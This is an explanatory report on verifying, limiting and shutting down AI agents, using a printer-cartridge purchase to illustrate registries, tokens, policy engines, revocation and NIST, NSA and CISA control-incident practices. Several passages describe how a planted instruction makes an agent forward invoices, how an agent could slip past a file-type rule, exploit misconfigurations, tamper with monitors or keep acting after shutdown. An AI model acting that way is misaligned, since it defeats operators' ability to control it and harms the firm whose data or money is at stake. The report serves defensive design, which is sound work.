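In a W3C mailing list message quoted by Karp (2025), Gaowei Chang wrote that a central registry gives callers one place to search and one way of naming agents, but that somebody has to govern it and it can become a barrier to entry. Chang wrote that decentralised systems such as blockchains resist censorship but are complex and costly, and their software is immature. Cards and name records are simpler distributed systems that avoid most of that cost, but only someone who knows the domain can find them. None of these systems covers agents whose owners publish nothing.

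A small developer can cheaply publish a key on a domain it already owns. Meunier and Major point out that the older alternative, buying a dedicated block of internet addresses, is expensive and needs specialist knowledge. But a site can still admit only signers on an approved list, which lets whoever keeps the list decide who gets in. The IETF proposal *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) would at least make such lists easier to replace. Signers would publish a card with their identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. A list would contain only addresses, so a site could consult several lists and still fetch the keys from each signer.

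Both designs leak information. The keeper of a central registry can see who looks up whom. With distributed keys, a site that fetches a directory reveals to the provider that it is checking one of the provider's agents. Public records may also show competitors or attackers which agents a company runs. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a system that lets a site separate wanted from unwanted traffic and limit the rate of requests without tying a request to a particular sender. That might be enough for a news site that wants to slow down crawlers, but the supplier has to know whom to ask if somebody disputes an order for four hundred cartridges.

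Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a much stricter, independent legal registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company, and they want organisations to admit only registered agents. The paper promotes its authors' own architecture, and such a rule would shut out any developer who could not meet the registry's conditions.

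Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a registry of trusted, secure agents, kept by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, according to the senator's office. Regulators should be able to quickly approve new services and curtail products that violate consumers' trust. The bill would also guarantee agents secure access to certain large online platforms, presumably for registered agents only, though the senator's summary does not link access to registration. NIST would identify open protocols and technical standards for functions such as authentication. An agent would have to make clear to websites that it has valid authorisation.

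Platforms now decide which agents to admit, and the registry could move some of that power to the FTC. Small developers might gain if approval were quick and cheap, but the summary doesn't specify fees, criteria or deadlines. Websites would also need a way to check that a request comes from a registered product, because a dishonest program could claim to be one. The FTC could provide this by linking each entry to the address where the product's signing keys are published. Removing a bad product would then take effect at each website only when that website next checked the registry. Like the Stop Rogue AI Act, the bill would have to pass before the present Congress ends.

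### Agents that do not declare themselves

Most web requests carry no signature, because people's browsers and most programs don't sign them. A site therefore learns nothing about a visitor from a missing signature. Meunier and Major say explicitly that an unsigned request is not evidence that the sender is automated or evading anything, and they leave such requests to the site's existing checks.

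Fingerprinting is one of those checks. A technical fingerprint combines details that the visitor's software reveals in ordinary use, such as the encryption options it offers when connecting, the browser's features and whether the visitor's internet address belongs to a household or a data centre. A behavioural fingerprint uses click timing, pointer movement, typing rhythm and the order in which the visitor opens pages. Together, they can suggest that a program is controlling the session, and sometimes which family of software the program belongs to.

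Fingerprints reveal much less about an agent that works in its user's own browser, because the address, login and technical fingerprint are then the user's and only the behaviour differs. They are also unreliable for telling an AI agent from an ordinary script, as are behavioural rules on laptops, and they cannot show whether anyone authorised the visit. Otsuka and colleagues describe a HUMAN Security product that distinguishes malicious bots from authorised agents by judging their origin and delegated authority.

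Accuracy measured at one point on the network does not carry over to another. For example, the traffic classifier in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* works from a point that a website does not occupy. A supplier choosing a detector needs to know its sensitivity (also called recall) and its false-alarm rate (the share of people it flags by mistake), both measured in sessions on sites like the supplier's own.

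Even good figures can mislead if agents are rare. Suppose that the supplier's site has 100,000 sessions in a month, of which 500 are by agents, and that the detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 0.95 × 500 = 475 agents and 0.01 × 99,500 = 995 people. Only 475 of the 1,470 flags, or 32%, are right. If the supplier blocked every flagged session, it would turn away about two people for each agent. In general, if agents make up a share *p* of sessions, *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

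share of flags that are right = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

In a trial with equal numbers of agents and people, 99% of the same detector's flags would be right. A vendor could truthfully quote that figure even though a smaller share would be right at the supplier's site. For 90% of flags to be right there, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one person in 1,900.

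If the supplier added a second, equally accurate detector and acted only when both flagged a session, it would act on about 451 agents and 10 people, provided the detectors' errors were independent. They are unlikely to be, because someone who uses a screen reader or strict privacy settings may look unusual to both detectors, just as two searches of a company's network can miss the same agents. It is therefore better to use a flag to trigger a mild response, such as confirming a large order by telephone. The draft on signed requests lets a site refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature, but a person flagged by mistake has no key to sign with.

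The figures also go out of date. Browser updates change technical fingerprints. When Chrome changed how it orders part of its opening message in 2023, fingerprints that depended on the order stopped matching it. New models change how fast agents work. Developers train detectors on the agents they know about, so the detectors may do worse on agents that appear later. Some operators also have a reason to avoid recognition. People's habits change too. If someone browses for a while and then lets an agent complete the order, the session fits neither the human nor the agent category.

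The supplier could easily miss the decline. If sensitivity fell from 95% to 60% while false alarms stayed the same, the detector would flag 300 agents and 995 people. The total flagged would drop by only 12%, from 1,470 to 1,295, while missed agents would rise from 25 to 200. To notice this, the supplier has to keep testing the detector on sessions that it knows come from an agent or from a person. It can send its own test agents through the site and ask volunteers to browse normally. Verified visitors provide more known agents at no extra cost, but the detector will probably score better on them than on undeclared agents, because their providers want sites to recognise them.

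## Verifying who an agent is and on whose authority it acts

When a printer assistant places an order, its signed request identifies the company that provides the assistant, but not who approved the order. Before shipping, the supplier needs to know which agent placed the order, who is responsible for that agent and what it is allowed to buy. The supplier may also want to know what software the agent is running. Each check needs its own mechanism. An individual draft at the IETF proposes a similar separation for agents in general, with distinct layers for identity, authorisation, attestation, evidence and trust.

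### Four questions about an agent

Workload identities show which agent is acting. A workload is a running program, and its identity is a name that it can prove with a cryptographic key instead of a password. The most mature scheme is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which has companion software called SPIRE. The firm first registers the assistant's name and the properties that the genuine program should have, such as the account it runs under and a digest of its packaged files. Otsuka and colleagues explain that when a program requests the assistant's credential, SPIRE checks those properties on the machine itself and issues a short-lived credential only if they match. A rogue program on the same machine therefore can't get the credential just by requesting it. Copies of the assistant that match one registration normally share a name, so an operator has to register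 them separately to tell them apart.

Two programs with such credentials can verify each other when they open an encrypted connection. But a request often passes through a gateway, where that connection ends, so the systems behind it can verify only the gateway, not the original sender. The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) group is working on tokens that travel with the request. The sender signs each request with its private key, so someone who copies the token without the key cannot use it.

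A workload's name doesn't identify who is responsible for it. Inside the firm, the inventory can link the name to an owner. The supplier needs a statement about the owner from a source it already trusts, such as a login server that the firm registered when it opened its account, or the firm's bank, which could sign a digital credential. AIMS, a draft architecture that Otsuka and colleagues discuss, would bind the agent's credential to the person or organisation that owns the agent.

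OAuth tokens and signed delegation are two ways to show what an agent is permitted to do. With OAuth, the firm's authorisation server issues a signed token that specifies the holder's permissions, and other systems rely on that signature. With signed delegation, the manager signs a permission for the assistant, the assistant signs a narrower one for the next agent, and whoever receives the request checks every signature. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) gives a sample permission for a shopping agent. It lists the addresses where the agent may place orders, caps the value of each transaction, allows up to 20 requests an hour between 8:00 and 20:00 Zurich time, sets an expiry date, and forbids further delegation. Kroehl represents the company behind the system, so the example illustrates the format but isn't independent evidence that it works.

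Attestation shows what software is running. In the usual hardware version, a chip in the computer holds a key certified by its manufacturer. As the machine starts, it computes a digest of each piece of software it loads, and the chip records the digests. A verifier then sends a random number, the chip signs it together with the digests, and the verifier compares the digests with those of approved versions. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. Engineers also call SPIRE's local check attestation, but the supplier sees only the resulting credential, so it has to trust the firm about that check.

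Attestation is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary server. If the model runs on a provider's computers, attesting a laptop shows only which program on it calls the model. The instructions and memory that shape the agent's behaviour can also change after the check. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to include a digest of the model's parameters in the agent's identity document, so that changing or replacing the model invalidates the identity. But the operator would need a new identity document after every model update, and a planted message would still work because it changes neither the model nor the program.

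### One purchase, from approval to order

Suppose the manager lets the assistant spend up to $500 on office supplies today. The assistant finds the cartridges for $180 at the supplier and passes the job to a second agent, which fills in order forms. The ordering agent needs much less authority than the assistant has. The firm can give it less by using token exchange, an OAuth extension that the IETF published in January 2020. An agent presents a token it holds and receives a new one for the next step.

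1. The manager logs in to the firm's authorisation server and approves the $500. The server gives the assistant token 1.
2. The assistant exchanges token 1 for token 2, which permits a single order of up to $200, and sends token 2 to the ordering agent.
3. The ordering agent presents token 2 along with its own workload credential. The server issues token 3, which only the supplier should accept.
4. The ordering agent sends the order and token 3 to the supplier, and signs the request with its own key.

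| Field | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | Firm's authorisation server | Firm's authorisation server | Firm's authorisation server |
| On behalf of (`sub`) | Office manager | Office manager | Office manager |
| Acting agent (`act`) | Assistant | Assistant | Ordering agent, and before it the assistant |
| Intended recipient (`aud`) | Firm's authorisation server | Ordering agent | Supplier |
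| Permission (`authorization_details`) | Office supplies, up to $500 in total | One order of cartridges from this supplier, up to $200 | One order of cartridges from this supplier, up to $200 |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 17:00 | 10:15 | 10:05 |
| Key the sender must hold (`cnf`) | Assistant's | Assistant's | Ordering agent's |

The supplier checks the signature on token 3 with the public key of the firm's server, and confirms that the token is meant for the supplier and has not expired. It then checks that the sender holds the ordering agent's key. In one method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the sender uses the key to sign the type of request, the address it is sent to and the time. The supplier then compares the order with the permission. It would accept cartridges for $180 but refuse cartridges for $240 or a coffee machine for $150. It also has to remember the token's serial number,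 or the ordering agent could place the $180 order twice.

To enforce the $500 limit, the authorisation server has to issue a narrower token at each step and also keep a running balance. Three $200 tokens are each narrower than token 1, but together they authorise $600. After issuing two $200 tokens, the server should issue a third for no more than $100.

The supplier never sees tokens 1 and 2, so it has to trust that the firm's server checked that the $200 fits within the $500. Token 3 can list the earlier agent, but the token-exchange standard forbids the supplier from basing its decision on that entry. Trusting the firm's server is reasonable when the firm has an account with the supplier and pays for its own server's mistakes. If the ordering agent belonged to another company with its own authorisation server, the supplier would have to decide whether to trust that server too.

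With signed delegation, the supplier could check the whole chain itself. The manager would sign a $500 permission for the assistant's key, the assistant would sign a $200 permission for the ordering agent's key, and the ordering agent would sign the $180 order. The supplier would check that each signer held the key authorised in the step before, and that 180 ≤ 200 ≤ 500.

Software can easily compare amounts, but it can't determine whether "printer consumables" is narrower than "office supplies" unless both companies use the same vocabulary. Otsuka and colleagues point out that services lack both a shared vocabulary and a widely deployed token format with a delegation chain that outsiders can verify. Signed delegation also makes the running balance harder to track, because the assistant could sign three $200 permissions without contacting any server.

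### Shared credentials and impersonation

The manager could avoid all this by giving the assistant her password for the supplier's site. Every order would then appear to come from her, and the only spending limit would be the one on her account. The ordering agent would need the password too, so she could not cut off one agent without cutting off the other. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes such sharing as common. Password sharing is a particular problem in finance and health care, where organisations need proof of who carried out a transaction. Agents that run on a laptop under the user's account cause the same confusion, even if nobody has shared a password.

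Companies also give agents API keys, fixed strings that a service accepts from anyone who has a copy. People often leave copies in configuration files and logs. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

Token exchange can reproduce the problem if the firm sets it up badly. The standard also allows impersonation, in which token 3 would contain the manager's name but not the agent's. The signature would be valid, and the supplier would record that the manager had placed the order herself.

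Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, gives a rule for setting an agent's identity and permissions in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent that does a job for the business, such as sorting support tickets, gets its own identity and permissions. An agent that does a task for one person also has its own identity, but each request carries the person's identity too, and the agent may do only what both are allowed to do. For example, an assistant with a $500 spending limit can spend up to $500 for a manager whose limit is $2,000, but only $100 for a clerk whose limit is $100.

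Thakker also recommends keeping long-lived secrets away from agents. A proxy, a program between the agent and the outside service, can attach a short-lived credential to each request so that the agent never holds it. But if the proxy does this for every request, whoever controls the agent can use the credential without seeing it. Thakker therefore recommends that the proxy check which agent is making the request and send credentials only to approved destinations.

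### The confused deputy

In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write in the folder where a computer company kept its billing records. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used authority from one party to carry out the instructions of another.

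AI agents are especially prone to this, because the model receives its instructions and the material it works on as the same kind of text. If the assistant follows a planted instruction to forward the firm's invoices, the mail server correctly identifies the assistant, confirms that it may send email, and sends the invoices. A stronger credential or an attested computer would not prevent this, because the identity check was already correct.

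Biometric Update reports that NIST would combine several controls against this attack. Explicit delegation would tie the assistant's requests to the cartridge purchase, and least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task needs) would block its access to old invoices. The firm would also keep its access rules outside the model, where text that the agent reads cannot alter them. Access decisions would be deterministic, meaning that the same request always gets the same answer under the same rules. If a planted message led the assistant to request a $240 order, the code enforcing the $200 limit would still reject it.

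These controls still allow misuse within the permission. A false review could steer the assistant towards $199 cartridges that don't fit the printer, and the order would pass every check. FAI's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents*, a response to NIST, claims that its proposed system, which ties each permission to a stated intention, has near-perfect resistance to prompt injection on standard benchmarks. But an intention to buy cartridges for under $200 covers the wrong ones as well. A tighter permission could specify the part number, but then the assistant could not choose a compatible replacement if that part were out of stock. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need.

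The firm could ask the manager to approve each order. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a protocol from the OpenID Foundation, sends a request to a person's registered device even if she has no browser session open. NIST warns in its August post that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them, and Otsuka and colleagues doubt that the method can keep up with the number of actions agents take. Requiring approval only for unusual actions, such as the first order from a new supplier, is more practical. Thakker makes a similar distinction for agents that maintain computer systems, which may propose a change but need a separate permission, and the same review as a person's change, before it is applied.

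### NIST's project and its ten tenets

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for them. It released its concept paper on agent identity on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the paper proposed adapting existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE. The paper's examples were agents for office work, cybersecurity and software development. NIST focused on organisations that can see and control their agents, so the first plan offered little to the supplier.

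The paper drew more than 600 responses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said at a conference that standards are usually more mature when the centre starts such a project. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, he also said that respondents disagreed about whether to evolve existing standards or replace them, and that more favoured evolving them. NIST also decided to include consumers' agents. It published its post on bad practices in August, then a summary of the comments, and then the ten tenets on 27 October.

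Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, written with Galluzzo, Bill Fisher of NIST and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE, presents the tenets as a starting design for agent identity systems. Grouped by purpose, they ask for the following:

- For accountability, each agent has its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
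- To limit damage, agents receive authority by delegation, and their access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- To keep people involved in serious decisions, the system brings them in as the stakes rise.
- To resist manipulation, the system keeps what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and makes access decisions deterministically.
- For later investigation, the system records actions in a trail that the agent cannot alter and that reveals tampering.

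Operators apply the tenets according to risk, so an agent that looks up opening hours would need fewer controls than one that spends money. NIST also states that "guardrails alone are insufficient" (guardrails are restrictions on the model's behaviour), and it acknowledges that present technology does not fully meet every tenet. In the cartridge purchase, a firm can already give each agent its own identity and a short-lived token, but delegation that several unrelated companies can check is much less developed. A laboratory would also need figures for words such as "minimal" and "temporary" before it could test a product against them.

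NIST plans demonstrations for organisations and consumers, followed by a practice guide in its SP 1800 series. The guide will contain example designs, build details and lessons from the laboratory. Operators will be able to copy a working arrangement from it, but following the guide will not certify that their own systems are secure.

### Grading the existing standards

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues graded ten standards and related documents for use with agents. "Available" means ready for production, "partial" means there are structural gaps, "fails" means the design is incompatible with agents, and "directional" means the concept is sound but the document gives no guidance on implementation. The grades are based on reading documents, not testing products. The last column of the table compares the grades with the specifications.

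| Standard or document | Grade and main reason | Does the specification support it? |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Partial: no delegation over several hops | Mostly. Token exchange can list earlier agents, but only for information |
| SAML, an older login standard | Fails: assumes a person at a browser | Too harsh. A 2009 extension can record delegation, though few would choose SAML for a new agent system |
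| SPIFFE and WIMSE | Available: identity only | Yes for SPIFFE, but WIMSE is still in development |
| MCP | Partial: identity out of scope | Only in part. It has optional authorisation rules for remote tool servers |
| A2A | Partial: gaps in token lifetime, scope and consent | Yes. A card can list the required login, but other protocols carry it out |
| OpenID Foundation's work on agents | Partial: approval requests cannot scale | Unclear, because the grade is for a white paper. CIBA itself is a finished specification |
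| AIMS | Partial: security section unwritten | Yes, for the early draft that they read |
| eIDAS 2.0, the EU's digital identity law | Infrastructure for people | Incomplete. The law also provides for organisations' wallets, which could identify an agent's owner |
| NIST's identity project | Directional | Yes, even after the tenets |
| OWASP's list of agent risks | Directional: no identity protocol | Yes, but a list of risks doesn't need one |

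The grade for OAuth understates what a single firm can do with it. The original 2012 specification already let a program obtain a token for itself with no user present, although Otsuka and colleagues write that OAuth assumes a person gives consent at the time. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token contain details such as the $200 limit, and the Transaction Tokens draft carries authorisation along a chain of calls inside one organisation's systems. Otsuka and colleagues' criticism is much stronger when the chain crosses several organisations.

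The assessment is also out of date on MCP. It dates OAuth support to January 2026, but the protocol's March 2025 revision already included it. Otsuka and colleagues add that an agent that logs in to a tool server gains access to every tool there. Since November 2025, however, a server has been able to require further permission for a particular request, so the agent's access depends on how the developer builds the server. Their warning about confused deputies still applies, because a tool that runs with the server's own privileges can do things that the agent's user could not.

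The grading is also uneven. SPIFFE and WIMSE are graded "available" even though they provide no authorisation, while A2A loses marks for leaving authorisation to other protocols. Separate grades for identity, ownership, permission and running software would be fairer and more useful to a buyer.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that agents need an identity infrastructure designed from first principles. In an August post, NIST is more optimistic, arguing that operators can already issue short-lived, tightly limited tokens that work with only one recipient. NIST has the better case for agents inside one firm. Otsuka and colleagues themselves provide some practical support for it, reporting that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production.

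### Privacy and anonymity

An identifier that is the same on every site would let sites track the person behind the agent. The usual solution is to give each site a different identifier. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, already allows this, so token 3 could contain a code for the manager that no other supplier receives. Only the firm's server could match the codes. But the server would still see every token it issued, and suppliers could link the orders through a delivery address or payment card.

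People can also read much of the web without giving their names, and they could lose that freedom if sites admitted only agents with a traceable owner. McMullen argues in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* that most decisions require one fact about a person, not their whole file. McMullen runs an identity company and so has a commercial interest in this view, but the technology exists. An agent can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid credential without revealing the contents, and the system can be designed so that a site can't link two visits by the same agent. However, a site could still demand a name. Reading a public page should normally require no identification, and a rule saying so would protect readers better than cryptography alone.

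The supplier still needs someone to ask about a disputed order. FAI's proposal would trace each delegation to a person's pseudonym. Someone must then keep a record of who is behind the pseudonym, which makes them a target for hackers and for governments that want to monitor people. For a $180 purchase, the firm could keep that record and answer to the supplier for the order, so the supplier would not need to know the manager's name.

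Some identity companies want to tie accounts more closely to the people who use them. Frances Zelazny of Prove, speaking at the same conference as Galluzzo, recommended binding a biometric, such as a face scan, to the account. That would give better evidence of who controls the account, but it would not show that the manager had approved these particular cartridges. If the biometric data were stolen, she also could not change her face the way she could replace a stolen key.

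## Limiting and stopping an agent

The printer assistant could still spend its $500 badly after the firm has checked its credential, so the firm also has to limit what the assistant can do and be able to stop it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains that an agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. These controls have to work outside the model, because telling the model to stop achieves little if the harness still lets it use the tools.

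### Limits on access and destinations

An operator starts with least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. Blocking an assistant's access to old invoices protects them from malicious instructions planted in a message only if the assistant can't reach them another way, such as through a manager's logged-in session. Someone has to estimate what access each task needs, and some tasks will fail because the agent was given too little. These failures are easy to spot because they produce error messages. Excess access causes no errors, so the operator has to look for it, for instance by listing permissions that an agent hasn't used for a month.

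An allowlist names the network destinations that an agent may contact and blocks the rest. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) recommends a strict allowlist where possible, with any necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. The printer assistant's list might contain the mail server, the two suppliers, the card processor and the model provider. If a supplier moves its checkout to a new domain, orders will fail until somebody updates the list.

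The list controls only where data goes first, so a permitted mail server will still deliver an invoice to any address. Signs of trouble include internet traffic that bypasses the gateway, and the sudden spikes in requests or unusually large data transfers that a security executive describes in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. The agencies also advise organisations to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. An operator should therefore try a forbidden connection from the agent's own environment, since the settings page shows only what the administrator intended.

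### A policy check outside the model

Permissions determine which systems an agent can reach. A policy check looks at each action, with its details, just before it happens. To make that possible, the operator writes the rules in a form that software can apply without interpretation. A short policy for the printer assistant might read:

```
default: deny
permit:  place_order    if supplier is approved and total <= $200
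forbid:  send_invoice   if recipient is outside the firm
hold:    place_order    if supplier is new and total <= $200
         approver: office manager
```

An order for $180 from a usual supplier goes through. The software blocks an invoice addressed to an outsider, whatever reason the model generates for sending it. An order from a new supplier waits for the manager. A $240 order matches none of the rules, so the software refuses it by default.

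*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that makes such decisions in three steps. The prototype intercepts the agent's request and extracts who is acting, what the action is and what it affects. A logic engine then checks those facts against the rules, and the surrounding software runs or blocks the action. The prototype refuses the request if there is any error or timeout. In one example, a rule forbids exporting regulated data, but a higher-ranking rule permits it for an agent that presents a credential from the compliance authority named in the policy. The manager's approval of a new supplier could work the same way.

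The prototype can also attach a duty to a permission. For example, it can allow an agent to install software but require the agent to notify the head of security, and it raises an alarm if the notice does not arrive by the deadline. Joshi and colleagues point out that two widely used policy languages, Rego and Cedar, have no built-in way to express such duties.

Each decision took under 10 milliseconds in preliminary tests on one machine. If an agent takes two actions a second, checking every action would use at most 2% of its time. The prototype only simulated credential verification, so a production system would be somewhat slower. Writing the rules and keeping them correct is a larger burden than the delay. Because errors lead to refusals, a broken policy engine halts every agent that depends on it.

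A planted message cannot change the rules, but the check applies only to actions that pass through it, and it relies on correct labels. If the software recognises invoices by file type, the assistant could paste an invoice into the body of an email and the rule would not apply. Staff soon complain about wrong refusals. To find wrong permissions, the operator has to compare the mail server's or supplier's records with the policy engine's decisions and look for actions with no matching decision.

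AI hardware suppliers have begun to offer such controls. In September, NVIDIA released open-source tools for securing the environment where agents run. An expert quoted in *As AI world debates security, NVIDIA releases open source tools for agents* (Johnson, 2026) saw the release as recognition that, after years of training models to behave safely, the industry needs more controls outside the models themselves.

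### Approvals, budgets and rates

Human approval ensures that a person has seen a high-stakes action before it takes effect, provided the software then carries out exactly what that person saw. If the price of a purchase changes after a manager approves it, the approval should lapse. Approval also takes time. An agent that takes two actions a second takes 7,200 an hour. If 1% of those need approval and each review takes a minute, each hour of the agent's activity creates 72 minutes of review, more than one reviewer can handle.

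NIST warns that approvers may begin to click without reading, which will show up in approval times. A better check is to insert a harmless request that the approver ought to refuse, and count how often it is approved. Organisations can also weaken approval without noticing. Joshi and colleagues cite financial services firms that gradually relaxed confirmation requirements and raised thresholds, until a system with high-risk powers still had only the oversight of a cautious pilot project. Keeping the thresholds in the policy file, with a name and date against every change, makes this gradual weakening visible.

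Budgets limit an agent's actions even when nobody is watching. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky recommends an "authority budget" that fixes in advance what an agent may read, change, send, spend or deploy. A spending cap limits how much money can be lost in total. A rate limit does not cap the total loss, but it gives people time to react. Both will sometimes block legitimate work, such as a rush of orders before a holiday. An agent that keeps hitting its limit deserves investigation, as does a group of agents that each stay under their own cap but together overspend.

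### Revocation

Suppose that the manager notices something wrong and revokes the agent's access. The authorisation server cancels the token at once, but many services never ask the server. They check the token's signature and expiry time themselves, and both still look valid. If an agent makes two actions a second and has just received a 15-minute token, it can complete

2 × 15 × 60 = 1,800 actions

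after the revocation. If the services check with the server every 60 seconds, the maximum falls to 2 × 60 = 120. In general, the maximum is *r* × *T*, where *r* is the agent's rate and *T* is the longest time that a service goes without learning of the revocation. If the order comes at a random moment in that interval, the average is half the maximum, or 900 and 60 actions in the two cases. A rate limit helps in the same proportion. At ten actions a minute, the maximums are 150 and 10.

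If services checked an agent's token before every action, revoking the token would stop everything except actions already under way. But a thousand agents each taking two actions a second would generate 2,000 checks a second, compared with about 17 if each agent used one service that checked once a minute. When the server that answers these checks is down, services must either refuse all requests, which stops legitimate work, or keep accepting tokens that the operator may have revoked. Under the OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, the server instead notifies services of changes. These notifications can be lost, so tokens still need short lifetimes.

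Revoking a credential blocks only that credential, and only at services that check for revocation. A copied API key, an open browser session or a token already issued to a sub-agent may keep working. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May said isolating one computer may not contain an agent connected to many services, so incident responders need to work from what the agent has authority to use. To test a revocation, the operator can present the old credential to each service and see which ones still accept it.

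### Shutdown

Shutting down an agent ends its processes but does not by itself cancel queued actions, and a scheduler may restart the agent a minute later. An operator should therefore revoke the agent's credentials first, then cancel queued work and sub-agents, stop the processes and disable automatic restarts. The shutdown has succeeded if nothing that could act is still running. New activity under the agent's name, or under credentials it had used, is a sign that the shutdown failed.

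ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* reports security company Check Point's view that a kill switch should be a last resort, because it can leave a software migration or a customer's request half finished. People also find ways around controls that interrupt them too readily. Check Point still recommends an immediate, automatic stop when an attacker has taken over an agent. When an agent is merely pursuing its task too hard, the company proposes blocking the dangerous step and offering a safe alternative. In Check Point's own laboratory experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as simple blocking, and agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without protection. The result needs independent confirmation because Check Point sells such products and the experiments did not test one in commercial use.

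The operator has to decide before an incident how much to shut down. Saul (2026), who heads an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to draw up a decision tree that covers what they can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation that cannot tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than it needs to. An accurate inventory of agents makes a smaller shutdown possible.

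Tsipursky describes a drill that would expose most of these failures. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, including a queued account update and a pending message to a vendor. Halfway through, the operator withdraws permission. Someone then independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded all of this. Homeland Security Newswire adds that organisations should also run such drills on agents working as a team, since tests of single agents can miss how agents behave as a group.

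### Measures that a standard could require

Organisations can compare their drills only if they all measure the same things. Four measures would cover most of what an operator needs to know.

| Measure | Definition | What the method has to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Time to revoke | Time from the operator's order until no service accepts the credential | The clock, and which services count |
| Share of sub-agents stopped | Sub-agents inactive by a deadline, divided by those running at the time of the order | The deadline, and an independent count of sub-agents |
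| Actions completed after the order | All actions that take effect after the order, including queued ones | What counts as one action, and the agent's rate |
| Work left in a safe state | Share of interrupted tasks that are finished, undone or paused without harm | The safe states for each task, agreed before the test |

Measuring the time to the agent's last action would make the stop look faster than it was if the agent happened to be idle. The tester should therefore keep presenting the agent's credential until every service refuses it.

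None of these figures is enough on its own. Suppose an agent has 20 sub-agents and 19 of them stop within seconds. The share stopped is 95%, but if the remaining one works for another 12 minutes at two actions a second, it completes 1,440 actions. This system would meet a standard that required only a high share stopped.

Stopping an agent quickly can also conflict with stopping it safely. If the printer assistant is cut off after paying for an order but before recording it, it may buy the cartridges again after a restart. Allowing ten seconds to finish the current step would avoid some of these cases, but an agent working at two actions a second could take up to 20 more actions in that time. A standard should therefore require speed and safety to be measured in the same test, with the stop orders given at random points in the task. Even after 50 stops without an unsafe result, the true failure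 rate could be up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

### The October practices of NIST, NSA and CISA

The three agencies published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026. They contain most of the controls above, but no numerical targets for them.

| Stage | Practice | Example of what the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Minimal access, an allowlist, and ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly |
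| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Severity scores, drills, outside auditors, and approval by senior leaders before a run |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watching the model, harness, host computer and network |
| Detect | 4. Secure monitors | Attacking the monitors in tests and keeping agents away from them |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keeping model weights, logs and the actions that controls rejected |
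| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stopping affected agents automatically, pausing similar ones and revoking credentials they accessed |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Telling everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were not its final target |
| Report | 9. Government | Meeting legal duties, then voluntarily sharing details of incidents and near-misses |
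| Report | 10. The public | Publishing information where appropriate |

Practice 6 also calls for shutdown policies that cover failed controls and monitors that go down or show signs of tampering, according to The Vanguard USA. Under such a policy, a fault in the monitoring software will sometimes stop healthy agents. In Practice 4, the agencies advise against relying on AI monitors alone, a common habit. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony to Congress by Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Painter said that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because people cannot read so much data.

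The practices deal with control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions against its operator's controls. The agent is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its data is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and one event can be both. A control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised use of physical machinery. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

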